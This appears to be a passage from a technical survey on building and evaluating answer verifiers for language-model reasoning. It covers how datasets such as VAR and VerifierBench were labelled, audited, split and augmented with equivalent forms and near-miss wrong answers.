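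On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly chosen replacements. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Across the 13 judges that Lee and colleagues tested, accuracy fell most on responses that matched the replacement reference. The judges often rejected these because the answer contradicted what they had learned in training. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what a judge had learned. Newer models and reasoning models did better. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 98.6% to 49.3% without reasoning but from 99.0% to 85.2% with it.

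A judge that overrides references is a problem even when the references are good. A reference may be more recent than the judge's training data, and a small verifier usually has less knowledge than the person who wrote the answer. The verifier's errors would also vary with its knowledge of each subject, whereas a wrong reference affects every tested model and can be corrected once. Lee and colleagues found that detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts did not solve the problem, so telling the judge never to question the reference may not be enough. Training it on labels that follow the reference even when the reference contradicts common knowledge might work better, though they did not test this.

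The case against the instruction is that references are often wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of them were correct because the references were incomplete or the equivalence checks had failed. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts behind answers to open-ended trivia and search questions. They estimated that about 30% of the answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A mismatch with the reference was therefore much weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a match was of a correct one.

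Feng and colleagues built a grader on this asymmetry. It generally accepts an answer that matches a reference, and otherwise uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia with only the question as the query. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error on correct answers was 0.082, against 0.198 for a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. On wrong answers its error was higher than the judge's, at 0.073 against 0.027. The grader also needs a search for each question. Mathematics has less room for this kind of gain because the reference is usually a single value.

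Liu and colleagues treat faulty references inconsistently. Their annotators labelled cases with a wrong reference "invalid", but in their prompts they reserve that label for faults in the response and forbid the judge to doubt the reference. On such a case, a judge that followed the prompt would label a correct answer "incorrect", which would count as an error in three-way scoring. Two-way scoring removes the conflict because it counts "invalid" as "incorrect".

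It is more workable for the team to repair the references beforehand and for the verifier to follow them. The team can find suspect references by looking for questions on which several strong models independently give the same answer and that answer differs from the reference. A person can then correct the reference, add a missing alternative or drop the question.

### Ten borderline cases

The table applies both sets of rules, read literally, to ten cases. Most of the cases are invented.

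| Case | VAR guide | CompassVerifier rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to simplify 6/8; reference 3/4, response 6/8 | Correct | Incorrect | VAR tests only equivalence; CompassVerifier also enforces the request to simplify |
| Reference "(III) thematic map", response "(III) location map" | Incorrect | Incorrect | The option text is wrong, although the label is right |
| Reference "5 March 1990", response "March 5, 1990" | Incorrect | Correct | VAR requires dates to match as strings; CompassVerifier accepts the same meaning |
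| Asked for one number whose square is 4; reference "2 or −2", response 2 | No specific rule | Correct | The reference lists alternatives, and the question asks for only one |
| Reference 1 + π, response 1 + 3.14 | Incorrect | Incorrect by the catalogue, correct by the 1% prompt | The values differ by 0.04% |
| Reference 3.14, response 3.146 | Incorrect | Incorrect by the catalogue, correct by the 1% prompt | The response rounds to 3.15 but is within 0.2% |
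| Response breaks off before giving an answer | Incorrect | Invalid | VAR has no third label |
| Response gives the right answer, then breaks off while checking it | Correct | Invalid | VAR judges the answer already given; CompassVerifier treats truncation as disqualifying |
| Response is irrelevant but contains the right answer | Incorrect | Invalid | Both reject a coincidental match |
| Reference is wrong, and the response gives the true answer | Incorrect | Invalid by the annotators' labels, incorrect by the prompts | VAR compares with the reference; CompassVerifier's materials conflict |

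If only a verdict of "correct" earns a reward, the two conventions clearly conflict on the unsimplified fraction, the date and the response that breaks off during a check. A team that combined the two datasets without relabelling such cases would train its verifier on contradictory examples. The team could instead relabel these cases to one standard, or include the relevant convention in each prompt so the verifier can learn to apply either.

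Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that anyone reporting correctness figures also report the verifier's version, how it extracts answers, any filtering rules and its known failures. The written matching rules need a version number too, because changing the rule on dates or rounding can raise a model's score without any change in its answers.

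## Collecting responses and labelling them with a strong model and human rechecking

Once the matching rules are written, a team needs training examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label. Responses are easy to collect because anyone can run existing models on existing benchmarks, but labelling them takes more work. For both VAR and VerifierBench, a strong language model, called the annotator model, supplied most of the labels, and people handled the cases where its labels were least certain. VAR includes easy cases, while VerifierBench leaves them out.

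### How VAR was built

The responses in VAR come from 19 language models run on 24 public question sets. The models have 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, except for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Five of them, QwQ-32B and four small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, write long reasoning before they answer. The questions are mostly in English and Chinese.

Each model answered under eight prompt formats, one for each combination of three choices. The prompt gave either five worked examples or none, did or did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, and did or did not require a closing sentence of the form "The answer is ...". The verifier's training data therefore includes both answers in a standard closing sentence and answers stated within a paragraph. The runs produced 191,600 responses.

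The developers drew three sets from this pool. The training set (36,941 examples) and the test set (5,194) cover the same 15 models and 17 question sets. The generalisation set (5,366) covers the other seven question sets and all 19 models, including four that supplied no training responses. The developers later added altered copies of some examples, which raised the totals to 43,204, 6,122 and 6,468 respectively. The counts below refer to these larger sets.

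The training examples are spread fairly evenly across models, each of which supplied between 2,588 and 3,231, but less evenly across questions. CLUEWSC, a Chinese dataset that tests which noun a pronoun refers to, supplied 5,008 of the 6,759 classification examples. Every training response except GPT-4o's came from a model with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A team whose verifier will check a stronger model should collect responses from models of that strength, since their answers tend to be harder to match against the reference.

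GPT-4o labelled every example twice, reasoning step by step both times but with different prompts. In the training set, people then rechecked the harder mathematics questions and every example on which the two labels disagreed. In the test and generalisation sets, they checked every example.

Eight annotators did this work over 15 working days. Six, with bachelor's degrees, did most of the labelling. The other two, with master's degrees, took the complex cases and settled disagreements between annotators. Annotators could skip questions outside their knowledge and leave them to someone better qualified. The test and generalisation sets held 10,560 examples before altered copies were added, so the team averaged at least 88 examples per person per day, not counting the training examples they rechecked.

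For each example, the annotators had the question, the response, the reference answer and the range of possible answers, but not GPT-4o's label. This is good practice, because a person who sees a proposed label is more likely to agree with it.

### How VerifierBench was built

Liu and colleagues started with far more responses, 1,325,293 in total, from 53 models, including large commercial ones, answering questions from 16 benchmarks. Some models supplied many more responses than others, with 49,003 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and only 669 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used disagreement between models to choose which to keep.

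Three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, first judged every response without writing out any reasoning. For three mathematics benchmarks, Math-Verify also judged the responses. If all the judgements agreed, the researchers treated the case as easy and discarded it.

DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then judged the remaining cases several times, reasoning step by step under a different prompt each time. Cases on which its verdicts agreed went into the training pool, which supplied 54,420 examples. Its verdicts still conflicted on many cases because no single prompt worked well on every benchmark. The researchers ran another round on some benchmarks with prompts written specifically for those benchmarks. Chinese SimpleQA, for instance, needed prompts in Chinese.

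Before sending the remaining disputes to people, the researchers used a string-matching script to remove duplicate responses, most of which were invalid, such as loops. They also used DeepSeek-V3 to find proof problems, open-ended questions and incomplete reference answers, none of which a verifier can judge from the reference alone. About 5,000 cases went to human annotators, who flagged more of the same problems. After a final round of filtering, 2,817 cases became the test set.

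About 4% of the original responses therefore ended up in the training pool and 0.2% in the test set. People labelled the test cases, but DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pool. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's labels may be wrong, and they added synthetic examples partly to make up for this.

### Keeping or dropping the easy cases

The choice of cases has a large effect on test scores. When GPT-4o gives its verdict directly, it is 20 points more accurate on VAR's test set than on VerifierBench. The two sets also use different labelling rules, but most of the gap probably comes from which cases were selected.

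Selecting cases by disagreement almost guarantees that the three Qwen2.5 models score low on VerifierBench. When the three disagree on a two-way verdict, at least one is wrong, so their average accuracy on such cases cannot exceed two-thirds. This limit is only approximate for the benchmark, because Math-Verify cast the dissenting vote in some cases and the prompts may have differed. Liu and colleagues tested the same models on the finished benchmark and reported scores of 57.9%, 57.4% and 63.8%, an average of 59.7%. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the three models check ordinary responses.

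Dropping easy cases makes sense for training because a model learns little from examples it already judges correctly. The filter also suited CompassVerifier because its developers fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5 models, and the filter removed much of what the starting model could already judge correctly.

The drawback is that if all three Qwen models made the same mistake, the case disappeared from the data. CompassVerifier then could not learn to correct the mistake, and VerifierBench cannot reveal it. Models from one family are especially likely to share mistakes. These three also wrote about 119,000 of the responses, or 9% of the total, so each sometimes judged its own responses.

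The available test results do not settle which choice is better. xVerify-8B and CompassVerifier-32B scored within a point of each other on the main VerifyBench set. Dropping easy cases did no obvious harm there, but the two models differ in size and in many other ways. A sensible compromise is to drop most of the cases on which the filter models agree, but keep a random sample and have a stronger model or people label it. The sample would keep some ordinary cases for training and show how often the filter models agree on a wrong label.

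### How closely GPT-4o agrees with people

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses to mathematics questions for their study of verifiers. To check its labels, two people independently labelled 1,000 examples, 200 from each of the study's four mathematics datasets and 200 from a set of general science questions. Averaged over the two people, agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 by Cohen's kappa and 0.98 by F1 score.

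Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two annotators each labelled 95% of responses "correct" at random, they would agree about 90% of the time without reading anything. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of examples on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

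GPT-4o and a person probably disagreed on about 3% of the examples, because invented counts with that rate reproduce the published kappa of 0.93 and F1 score of 0.98. Suppose each labels 710 of 1,000 responses "correct", and they disagree on 30, with 15 going each way. They agree on 970, and chance agreement is 0.71² + 0.29², or 0.588, so kappa is (0.970 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588), or 0.93. Both label 695 responses "correct", so the F1 score is 1,390 / 1,420, or 0.98.

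Kappa ranged from 0.91 on the science questions and on Skywork-OR1, one of the harder mathematics sets, to 0.96 on DeepscaleR. Some of the disagreements may be the person's mistakes, but the researchers did not select these responses for difficulty, so agreement on disputed cases would be lower.

VAR reports a similar figure. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its verdicts differed from the final labels on 3.05% of the test set. This figure may be too low because GPT-4o also helped label that set.

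### What agreement between two passes can hide

Labelling everything twice catches mistakes that vary from one pass to the next, such as a slip in algebra or a misread line, but not mistakes the model makes every time. GPT-4o will often give the same wrong label twice because it tends to override references, which Lee and colleagues could not fix with better prompts. Both passes can also give the same wrong label if both prompts leave out a rule, as VAR's did for answers whose option letter and text disagree.

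A short calculation shows why the disagreement rate alone is not enough to judge the labels. Let e be the share of examples that one pass gets wrong, and assume it is the same for both passes. Let s be the share that both get wrong, and D the share on which they disagree. With only two possible labels, two wrong passes always agree, so a disagreement means that exactly one pass is wrong. Therefore D = 2(e − s), or:

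s = e − D/2

For a given error rate, fewer disagreements mean more hidden errors. A low disagreement rate is reassuring only if the team knows from human labels that the error rate is low too.

In VAR's published test-set figures, GPT-4o with reasoning differed from the final labels on 4.12% of mathematics examples, 3.37% of short answers, 2.77% of multiple-choice examples and 0.62% of classification examples. Mathematics was therefore the right type to recheck first. As a rough estimate, at these rates one pass would mislabel about 660 of the 27,366 training examples in the other three types, or 2.4%.

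If the errors in the two passes were independent within each question type, both passes would be wrong on only about 19 examples. If every error recurred in the second pass, the passes would never disagree, and all 660 wrong labels would stay in the data. If the passes disagreed on 2.4% of examples, both would be wrong on another 1.2%, and about 330 wrong labels would remain after people corrected the disagreements.

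A team that labels its test set as VAR's developers did can estimate s without extra labelling. Each test example has two labels from the annotator model and one from a person. If the training and test sets come from the same sources, the share of test examples where the two model labels agree but the person overrules them is an estimate of s for the training set.

### How many labels to audit

Without such a test set, the team can have people check a random sample of the labels on which the two passes agreed. If a share s of these labels is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − s)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest sample with a 95% chance of including at least one error, assuming the two passes agreed on all 27,366 examples.

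| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels among 27,366 | Labels to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 657 | 124 |
| 1.2% | 328 | 249 |
| 0.5% | 137 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 2,995 |

If people check 598 labels and find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong. At the pace of VAR's annotators, one person could check that many in no more than seven working days. Measuring the error rate takes a larger sample than detecting that errors exist. If the true rate is 1.2%, estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 1,800 labels.

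Xu and colleagues did a small audit of this kind when they checked 200 false negatives by hand and found one mistake. This is a good result, but with a sample this small the true error rate could be as high as 2.75%, or about 2,400 of the 87,000 answers they had counted.

A purely random audit can miss errors concentrated in one type of answer. If dates make up 2% of the data, a sample of 598 will include about 12, which is too few to show whether the annotator model handles dates well. It is better to sample each answer type separately. Auditors also make mistakes, and if they are wrong 1% of the time, they will report errors in about 1% of correct labels, so a second person should review every label that an auditor wants to change.

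The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Wrong labels scattered at random weaken the training signal slightly, but if all 330 mark correct dates as wrong because they are written in a different order from the reference, the verifier will learn to reject such dates. When an audit finds an error, the team should therefore look for similar cases and relabel all of them.

### Whether annotator models accept too much or too little

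Most of the disputed cases in VerifierBench turned out to be incorrect responses. Liu and colleagues read this as a possible sign of false positives, because when judges disagree about a wrong answer, at least one of them must have accepted it.

However, the result also depends on how many of the original responses were wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are correct and 800 are wrong, and judges disagree on 10% of each group. The disputed cases will include 20 correct responses and 80 wrong ones, even though the judges have no bias either way. Some of the benchmarks behind VerifierBench, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are so hard that most models of the time got most questions wrong.

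The scores on the finished benchmark point the other way. Accuracy gives a model's total number of errors, and the F1 score then gives the number of correct answers it accepted. Applied to each of the four subject areas in VerifierBench and added up, this calculation gives the following approximate counts for the annotator models behind the two datasets:

| Model | Correct responses rejected (of 1,092) | Wrong or invalid responses accepted (of 1,725) |
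|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 562 (51%) | 150 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 352 (32%) | 269 (16%) |

Both models rejected correct answers much more often than they accepted wrong ones. GPT-4o did especially badly on formulas, accepting only about 7 correct ones. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86, so GPT-4o must have rejected at least 79.

These figures overstate the error rates in ordinary labelling because the model gave its verdicts without reasoning, on cases selected because they were disputed. They still show that a team cannot assume its annotator model errs mostly by accepting wrong answers. An audit should report false positives and false negatives separately for each type of answer, because the remedies differ. If the annotator model rejects correct formulas, people should recheck the formulas it labelled "incorrect", since checking the ones it accepted would find few errors.

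### Biases that the verifier inherits

A verifier trained on a model's labels learns that model's tendencies along with the task. Liu and colleagues describe xVerify as a distillation of GPT-4o's abilities, and both models do poorly on VerifierBench's formula questions. GPT-4o has an F1 score of 11.0% and xVerify-8B has 24.8%, compared with 61.2% for CompassVerifier-7B. But xVerify may not have inherited this weakness from GPT-4o. People had rechecked the harder mathematics labels in VAR, and Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained on either dataset, also scores only 18.4%. CompassVerifier's training data included more than 18,000 extra examples about formulas, which may account for much of its lead.

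GPT-4o wrote 2,691 of VAR's training responses, about 6% of the set, and also labelled them. Earlier research found that judges tend to give higher ratings to models from their own family. VAR's developers were aware of this problem and trained 14 verifiers from five model families, all of which scored above 95%. This shows that the method works with different starting models, but not whether the labels favour GPT-4o, because all 14 verifiers learned from the same labels. A better check would be to compare how often people overruled GPT-4o's labels on its own responses with how often they did so on other models' responses.

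Using a different model for the second annotation pass would reduce shared errors, although models trained on similar text will still share some. If the budget allows only two passes, two models from different families are probably better than one model with two prompts. Both models need the full matching rules, since any missing rule would leave both without guidance on the same cases.

In their survey of reasoning data, Li and colleagues warn that synthetic data can pass on a teacher model's preferences and the effects of the filters used to select it. They recommend that this history be part of the record for each sample. For a verifier, each example should carry:

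- the model that wrote the response, and the prompt format
- the annotator model's version, its prompt and the label from each pass
- any human label, and the version of the matching rules behind it
- the filter that the example passed, and whether it belongs to training or test data.

If an audit later shows that one prompt produced bad labels for dates, the team can find and relabel those examples without rebuilding the dataset.

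### Balancing the labels

If most training examples have the same label, a verifier can do fairly well by choosing that label whenever it is unsure. It may then make too many errors when the mix of responses changes, as it does in reinforcement learning when the model being trained improves.

About 48% of the responses in VAR's test set are correct, but the share varies by question type. About 70% of the classification responses are correct, compared with roughly 38% of the short answers. If the training set has similar proportions, a verifier could learn that classification answers are usually right and rely on that instead of comparing each answer with its reference.

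In VerifierBench, 39% of the test cases are correct, 54% are incorrect and 7% are invalid. The share of incorrect cases would have been larger, but Liu and colleagues removed those that closely resembled others. This keeps more variety than deleting cases at random would.

The most thorough way to balance the labels is to choose equal numbers of correct and wrong responses to each question. The verifier then can't predict the label from the question alone, so it has to compare the answers. This isn't possible for questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong, but a team can balance the labels for those within each question set instead.

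### Near-duplicates and splitting by question

Running many models on the same questions produces many similar responses. With 15 models and eight prompt formats, one question can yield 120 responses, many of which may end with the same wrong answer. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, but VAR's training set has 1,333 examples from it and the test set has another 186. These 186 examples are much weaker evidence than 186 separate questions would be, because a verifier that misunderstands one reference answer may misjudge every response to that question.

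Near-duplicates do more harm when they appear in both the training and test data. If the verifier was trained on a question, its reference answer and the usual wrong answers, its test score will partly reflect memorization. The effect is smaller than for a model that has to solve the question, because a verifier always receives the reference answer, but the score can still overstate the verifier's accuracy on new questions.

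The solution is to split by question, so that all responses to a question go into the same set. VAR's developers split the entries in each question set 2 to 1 into training and test parts. This keeps the same question from appearing in both parts only if each question appears once in the original set, and the sizes they report suggest that some appear several times.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes in three versions of 546, 448 and 198 questions, and each smaller version is a subset of the larger ones. VAR's developers list 794 training entries and 398 test entries from GPQA. The total, 1,192, is the sum of the three versions, so they seem to have pooled all three. If they assigned each entry at random, about 243 of the 546 distinct questions would have copies in both the training and test sets.

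MGSM has a similar issue. It contains 250 school mathematics problems and eight worked examples, each in 11 languages, for a total of 2,838 entries. VAR lists 1,892 for training and 946 for testing, which again adds up to the full dataset. A random split would put nearly every problem in both parts, in different languages.

The generalisation set is safer because it uses different question sets, although it isn't completely separate from the training set. It includes MMLU-Redux, a rechecked selection of questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and the training set includes MMLU-Pro, which also reuses MMLU questions. The seven-billion-parameter xVerify model's accuracy drops by 1.1 points from the test set to the generalisation set. GPT-4o, which had no training on VAR, drops by 0.2 points when it gives its verdicts directly. Familiar questions, question sets and models together therefore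 seem to inflate the test scores by only about one point.

Liu and colleagues made sure that VerifierBench's test set does not overlap with CompassVerifier's training data. This could mean that the two share no examples or, more strictly, no questions. The difference matters because the filters worked on individual responses. Of three responses to the same question, one could have been discarded as easy, another added to the training pool and the third sent to people for the test set.

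To split the data reliably into training and test sets, a team should first group all versions of each question. Exact copies are easy to find after removing differences in spacing, capitalization and option order. A text-similarity search can find reworded copies, and the original question numbers can often link translations. The team should then assign each whole group to one set before making any altered examples, so that every altered copy stays in the same set as its original.

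## Augmenting the data to cover varied answer forms

Data augmentation creates new labelled examples by altering existing ones in ways whose effect on the label is known. If a response of "27000" is correct, it remains correct when the number is rewritten as "2.7 × 10⁴", so nobody has to label it again. Teams do this because collected responses contain few examples of rare notations. If one response in a thousand had its number written in words, VAR's 36,941 original training examples would include about 37 such responses. A verifier trained on so few may treat the unfamiliar form as a mismatch and reject a correct answer.

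The way a team collects responses can also narrow the range of answer forms. About 55% of VAR's training responses came from prompts that required a closing sentence of the form "The answer is ...". A verifier could learn to look for that sentence and misjudge responses that end differently.

### VAR's three methods

Chen and colleagues altered multiple-choice questions by replacing the option letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, so that B became 2 or II, and by randomly adding or removing wrong options (distractors). A verifier trained on renumbered options has to match the answer against the labels in the question, because those labels aren't always letters.

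For mathematics, they asked GPT-4o to write three to five equivalent expressions of an answer. One example in their prompt is a problem about a volcanic ash cloud with a radius of 2,700 feet, and the suggested forms include "2.7×10^3", "2700.0" and "Two thousand seven hundred". They rewrote reference answers in this way and, separately, the final answers in responses. Neither change affects whether a response is labeled correct, because the value stays the same.

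The third method varies the closing sentence. Chen and colleagues used only responses to the prompts that required a fixed closing sentence, which made the sentence easy to find. They rewrote it with 20 phrasings, 18 wrappers (symbols around the answer, such as square brackets) and 5 delimiters (such as a colon before the answer). These could combine into 1,800 patterns, and the paper reports more than 1,000. A person can check the 43 components one by one and then read a sample of the combinations. Some combinations can change the answer's meaning. A dash used as a delimiter would turn 5 into −5, and square brackets around the two roots "0, 1" would turn them into an interval.

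After augmentation, the training set had 43,204 examples, 6,263 more than before. The four altered multiple-choice sets contain 6,264 examples, one more than the total increase, so the other two methods seem to have changed existing examples without adding new ones. Chen and colleagues give no scores for a verifier trained without augmentation, so their results don't show how much these methods helped.

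### Near misses

If a team rewrites only correct responses, the verifier can learn to accept answers based on their form. Suppose a training set has 40 answers in scientific notation, 20 of them correct, and the team adds 500 correct variants in the same notation. Now 520 of the 540, or 96%, are correct. A verifier can score well on these answers by accepting all of them without checking the exponent, but it will then accept 2.7 × 10³ when the reference is 27,000.

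The remedy is to add near misses, which are wrong answers that closely resemble correct ones. The table uses one invented question, "Sixty bags of rice weigh 450 g each. What is their total mass?", whose reference answer is 27,000 g. Each row has a correct variant and a near miss in the same form.

| Form | Labelled "correct" | Labelled "incorrect" | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thousands separator | 27000 g | −27000 g | Sign |
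| Added decimal place | 27,000.0 g | 270,000 g | Lost decimal point |
| Scientific notation | 2.7 × 10⁴ g | 2.7 × 10³ g | Exponent |
| Words | twenty-seven thousand grams | twenty-seven hundred grams | Factor of ten |
| Converted unit | 27 kg | 27 g | Unit |
| Rewritten closing sentence | The most suitable answer is: [27,000 g] | The bags weigh 27,000 g, or 450 g each. The most suitable answer is: [450 g] | Wrong value chosen as the final answer |

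Both labels occur in every form, so the verifier can't predict the label from the form and has to compare the values. The last near miss contains the reference answer but gives a different final answer, so training on it teaches the verifier not to accept a response just because the right number appears in it.

A program can make most near misses by shifting an exponent, changing a unit or flipping a sign. It should compare each result with every acceptable answer before labelling it "incorrect", because the change can produce another correct answer. For example, this can happen when the program flips the sign of an answer whose reference is "2 or −2".

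The training data needs real mistakes as well as near misses made by a program. One VAR question asks how many dogs are in a pool with two people if there are 24 legs in all. The answer is 5, but the response forgets that a dog has four legs and gives 10. A rule that changes exponents or signs wouldn't produce that error. Rewriting the wrong answer as "ten dogs" or "10.0" keeps the realistic mistake and puts it in a rarer form, so a team should rewrite its wrong responses as well as its correct ones.

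Too many near misses would teach the verifier to reject rare forms. Including roughly equal numbers of examples with each label in every form avoids both this problem and the opposite one, where the verifier learns to accept rare forms whether or not the answer is correct.

### CompassVerifier's synthetic examples

Liu and colleagues added 42,412 synthetic examples to the 54,420 from their filtering process, so about 44% of CompassVerifier's training set is synthetic. The synthetic examples either use rewritten formulas or are built from common errors.

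The 18,118 formula examples cover 14 scientific and engineering disciplines. The researchers first put each reference answer into a standard form. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote one to three alternatives, which could be algebraic rearrangements (such as √2/2 for 1/√2), decimals that keep the full precision, or equivalent fractions and integers. A symbolic algebra engine tested every alternative against the original, and subject experts reviewed some of them. This is safer than relying on DeepSeek-V3 alone because bad alternatives are usually discarded before they become wrong labels.

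The other 24,294 examples come from the error patterns that Liu and colleagues had catalogued. (The paper's text also gives this number as 224,294, but only the smaller figure fits the total in its table.) The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to turn the patterns into 34 templates. Each template describes a kind of question, with any constraints on the answer's content or format, and a kind of error, with its location and severity. DeepSeek-V3 then used the templates to write new examples, mostly borderline ones, in fields ranging from topology to bridge design.

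One of the patterns, for example, covers responses that write a very large number as a power. If the reference is 1,048,576, a template for this pattern could produce the incorrect response 2¹⁹, which equals 524,288. A matching correct example would give 2²⁰. Roughly half of the published patterns call for the label "incorrect", so this method supplies near misses, which rewriting formulas does not.

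Each of these examples gets its label from the template, so the label is wrong whenever DeepSeek-V3 fails to follow the template. If the model is asked to write a wrong power but writes the right one, the example trains the verifier to reject a correct answer. Liu and colleagues describe an automatic check only for the formula variants. A team could check the others by having a different model label each one without seeing the template, then having a person review any example where the two labels differ.

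Liu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model with and without each kind of example and tested it on VerifierBench. The sizes in the table are based on the assumption that each run used all the examples of the kinds listed.

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered responses only | 54,420 | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| With formula variants | 72,538 | 86.7% | 82.8% |
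| With error-pattern examples | 78,714 | 86.4% | 82.0% |
| With both | 96,832 | 87.5% | 83.4% |

Adding only the formula variants raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and adding only the other kind of example raised it by 2.4. Adding both raised it by 3.5 points, less than the sum of 5.1, so they seem to correct some of the same errors. The formula variants did slightly better with fewer examples, but a difference of 0.3 points on 2,817 test cases is too small to show which kind is more useful.

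The gains are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the augmented runs had between 33% and 78% more training data, and Liu and colleagues did not test adding the same number of ordinary examples, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. Second, the error patterns came from about 5,000 human-checked cases, which appear to be the same cases from which the researchers selected the test set. If so, the templates were tailored to the kinds of error in the test, even if no test example leaked into training. A fairer comparison would repeat the experiment on a test set built by someone else.

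Even with both kinds of example, formulas remained the hardest of the seven answer types in VerifierBench. CompassVerifier-7B judged 71.1% of them correctly, compared with 95.6% of multiple-choice answers.

### Varying the prompt and the reasoning

A verifier can also become too dependent on the wording of its instructions. Liu and colleagues collected prompts for more than 20 types of task and had DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase them, restructure them and add detail. During training, they paired examples with randomly chosen prompts to teach the verifier to give the same verdict however the instructions were worded.

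On the harder part of VerifyBench, CompassVerifier-32B's accuracy was 89.7% with its own prompt and 86.8% with the prompt supplied with the test. xVerify, which was trained with one prompt, could not follow the supplied prompt at all. However, training on varied prompts did not make CompassVerifier fully robust. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of xVerify's prompt on the same test, and accuracy fell from 87.5% to 80.3% for CompassVerifier-7B and from 88.3% to 84.7% for CompassVerifier-32B.

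Liu and colleagues also altered long responses from reasoning models by cutting out parts of the reasoning, such as the first 20%, 40% or 60%, and replacing the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. This exposes the verifier to responses that start partway through the reasoning or lack the usual markers. Liu and colleagues report no separate results for the varied prompts or the shortened reasoning.

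### Equivalent answers in physics, chemistry and biology

Outside mathematics, recognising an equivalent answer often takes knowledge of the subject. For example, an algebra engine can't tell that "ethanol", "EtOH", "C2H5OH" and "CCO" all refer to the same solvent. The last is in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text.

Zheng and colleagues included many such cases in SCI-VerifyBench, a test set with 500 examples in each of five areas: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. In each area, 350 examples are responses that models actually wrote and 150 are rewritten answers. To produce the rewritten ones, the researchers chose 500 questions per area and had language models write five equivalents of each reference answer. They used 21 different prompts, including nine for chemistry and five for biology, because each type of question allows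 different changes:

- In physics, the prompts ask for changes of unit and notation. A separation of 7.16 mm can become 0.00716 m or 7,160 μm.
- In chemistry, they ask for other names, formulas and structural notations. A yield of 85% can become 0.85.
- In biology, a protein sequence can use one-letter or three-letter codes for its amino acids. The folded structure of an RNA molecule can be a string of dots and brackets, in which matching brackets mark paired bases, or a list of the paired positions.

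Many of the sample answers in these prompts are not equivalent to the answers they are meant to restate. The prompt for reaction temperatures gives "ice bath" and "room temperature" as forms of 80 °C. The prompt for solvents gives "polar protic solvent" for ethanol, although water is also a polar protic solvent. The mathematics prompt rewrites the interval from 0 to 1 as a set of five numbers. A model that follows these examples will produce wrong answers labelled as equivalents.

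The later checks are therefore important. Five language models first reviewed the rewritten answers, and the researchers discarded and regenerated any that several models agreed were clearly invalid. Five models then labelled all the collected and rewritten answers, and the researchers kept those on which the models disagreed. Human experts labelled 5,000 of the most disputed cases. At least two experts judged each case, with a third if they disagreed, and only cases on which all the experts agreed could enter the test set.

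This process can turn a bad rewrite into a useful near miss, since an expert who sees "ice bath" beside 80 °C will label it "incorrect". But the experts counted two answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other, and that rule doesn't depend on what the question asks for. One chemistry question gives the systematic name of a compound and asks for its SMILES notation. One of the generated "equivalents" is the same name, copied from the question, which identifies the right molecule but does not answer the question. Zheng and colleagues also built a training set of 14,000 examples. Language models supplied most of its labels, so errors of this kind are more likely to remain there.

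GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics, compared with 82.6% on all 500 mathematics examples and 74.6% on all 500 physics examples. If the lower scores cover the 150 rewritten answers in each subject, GPT-5 must have judged more than 96% of the collected mathematics responses and more than 85% of the collected physics responses correctly, and most of its mathematics errors came from rewritten answers. GPT-5 would misjudge ordinary rewrites less often than these scores suggest, because the researchers favoured cases on which other models disagreed. Some of its errors may also be disagreements about the rules, such as whether 3.14159 is an acceptable form of π.

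### How augmentation corrupts labels

Each alteration relies on the assumption that some property of the answer determines the label. When the assumption is false, the alteration produces wrong labels, often many of the same kind.

Equivalent formulas can be mislabeled as correct when the question asks for a particular form. For example, if the question asks to expand (x + 1)², the reference is x² + 2x + 1, but an algebra engine will also accept (x + 1)², which only repeats the question. CompassVerifier's rules would label that answer "incorrect", but the VAR guide would not. GPT-4o could not have applied the stricter rule when it rewrote responses for VAR, because its prompt contained only the closing sentence, not the question.

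Before rewriting an answer, the team can search its question for instructions such as "simplify", "expand", "factorise", "exact" or "to two decimal places". A keyword search will miss instructions in other languages or unusual wording, so a language model should also read the question and decide whether it requires a particular form. If it does, the team can either leave the answer unchanged or keep the rewritten version and label it according to the team's matching rules. The second option is more useful because it gives the verifier examples of when equivalence is not enough.

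Converting a fraction or a root to a decimal can easily lose precision. Writing 1/8 as 0.125 is exact, but writing 1/3 as 0.333 is not. A program can detect this by converting each decimal to an exact fraction and discarding variants that differ from the original value. It would discard 0.333 because 333/1000 does not equal 1/3. This check is too strict for physical quantities, since 80 °C is exactly 353.15 K but most chemists would accept 353 K. Those questions need a tolerance stored with the reference answer.

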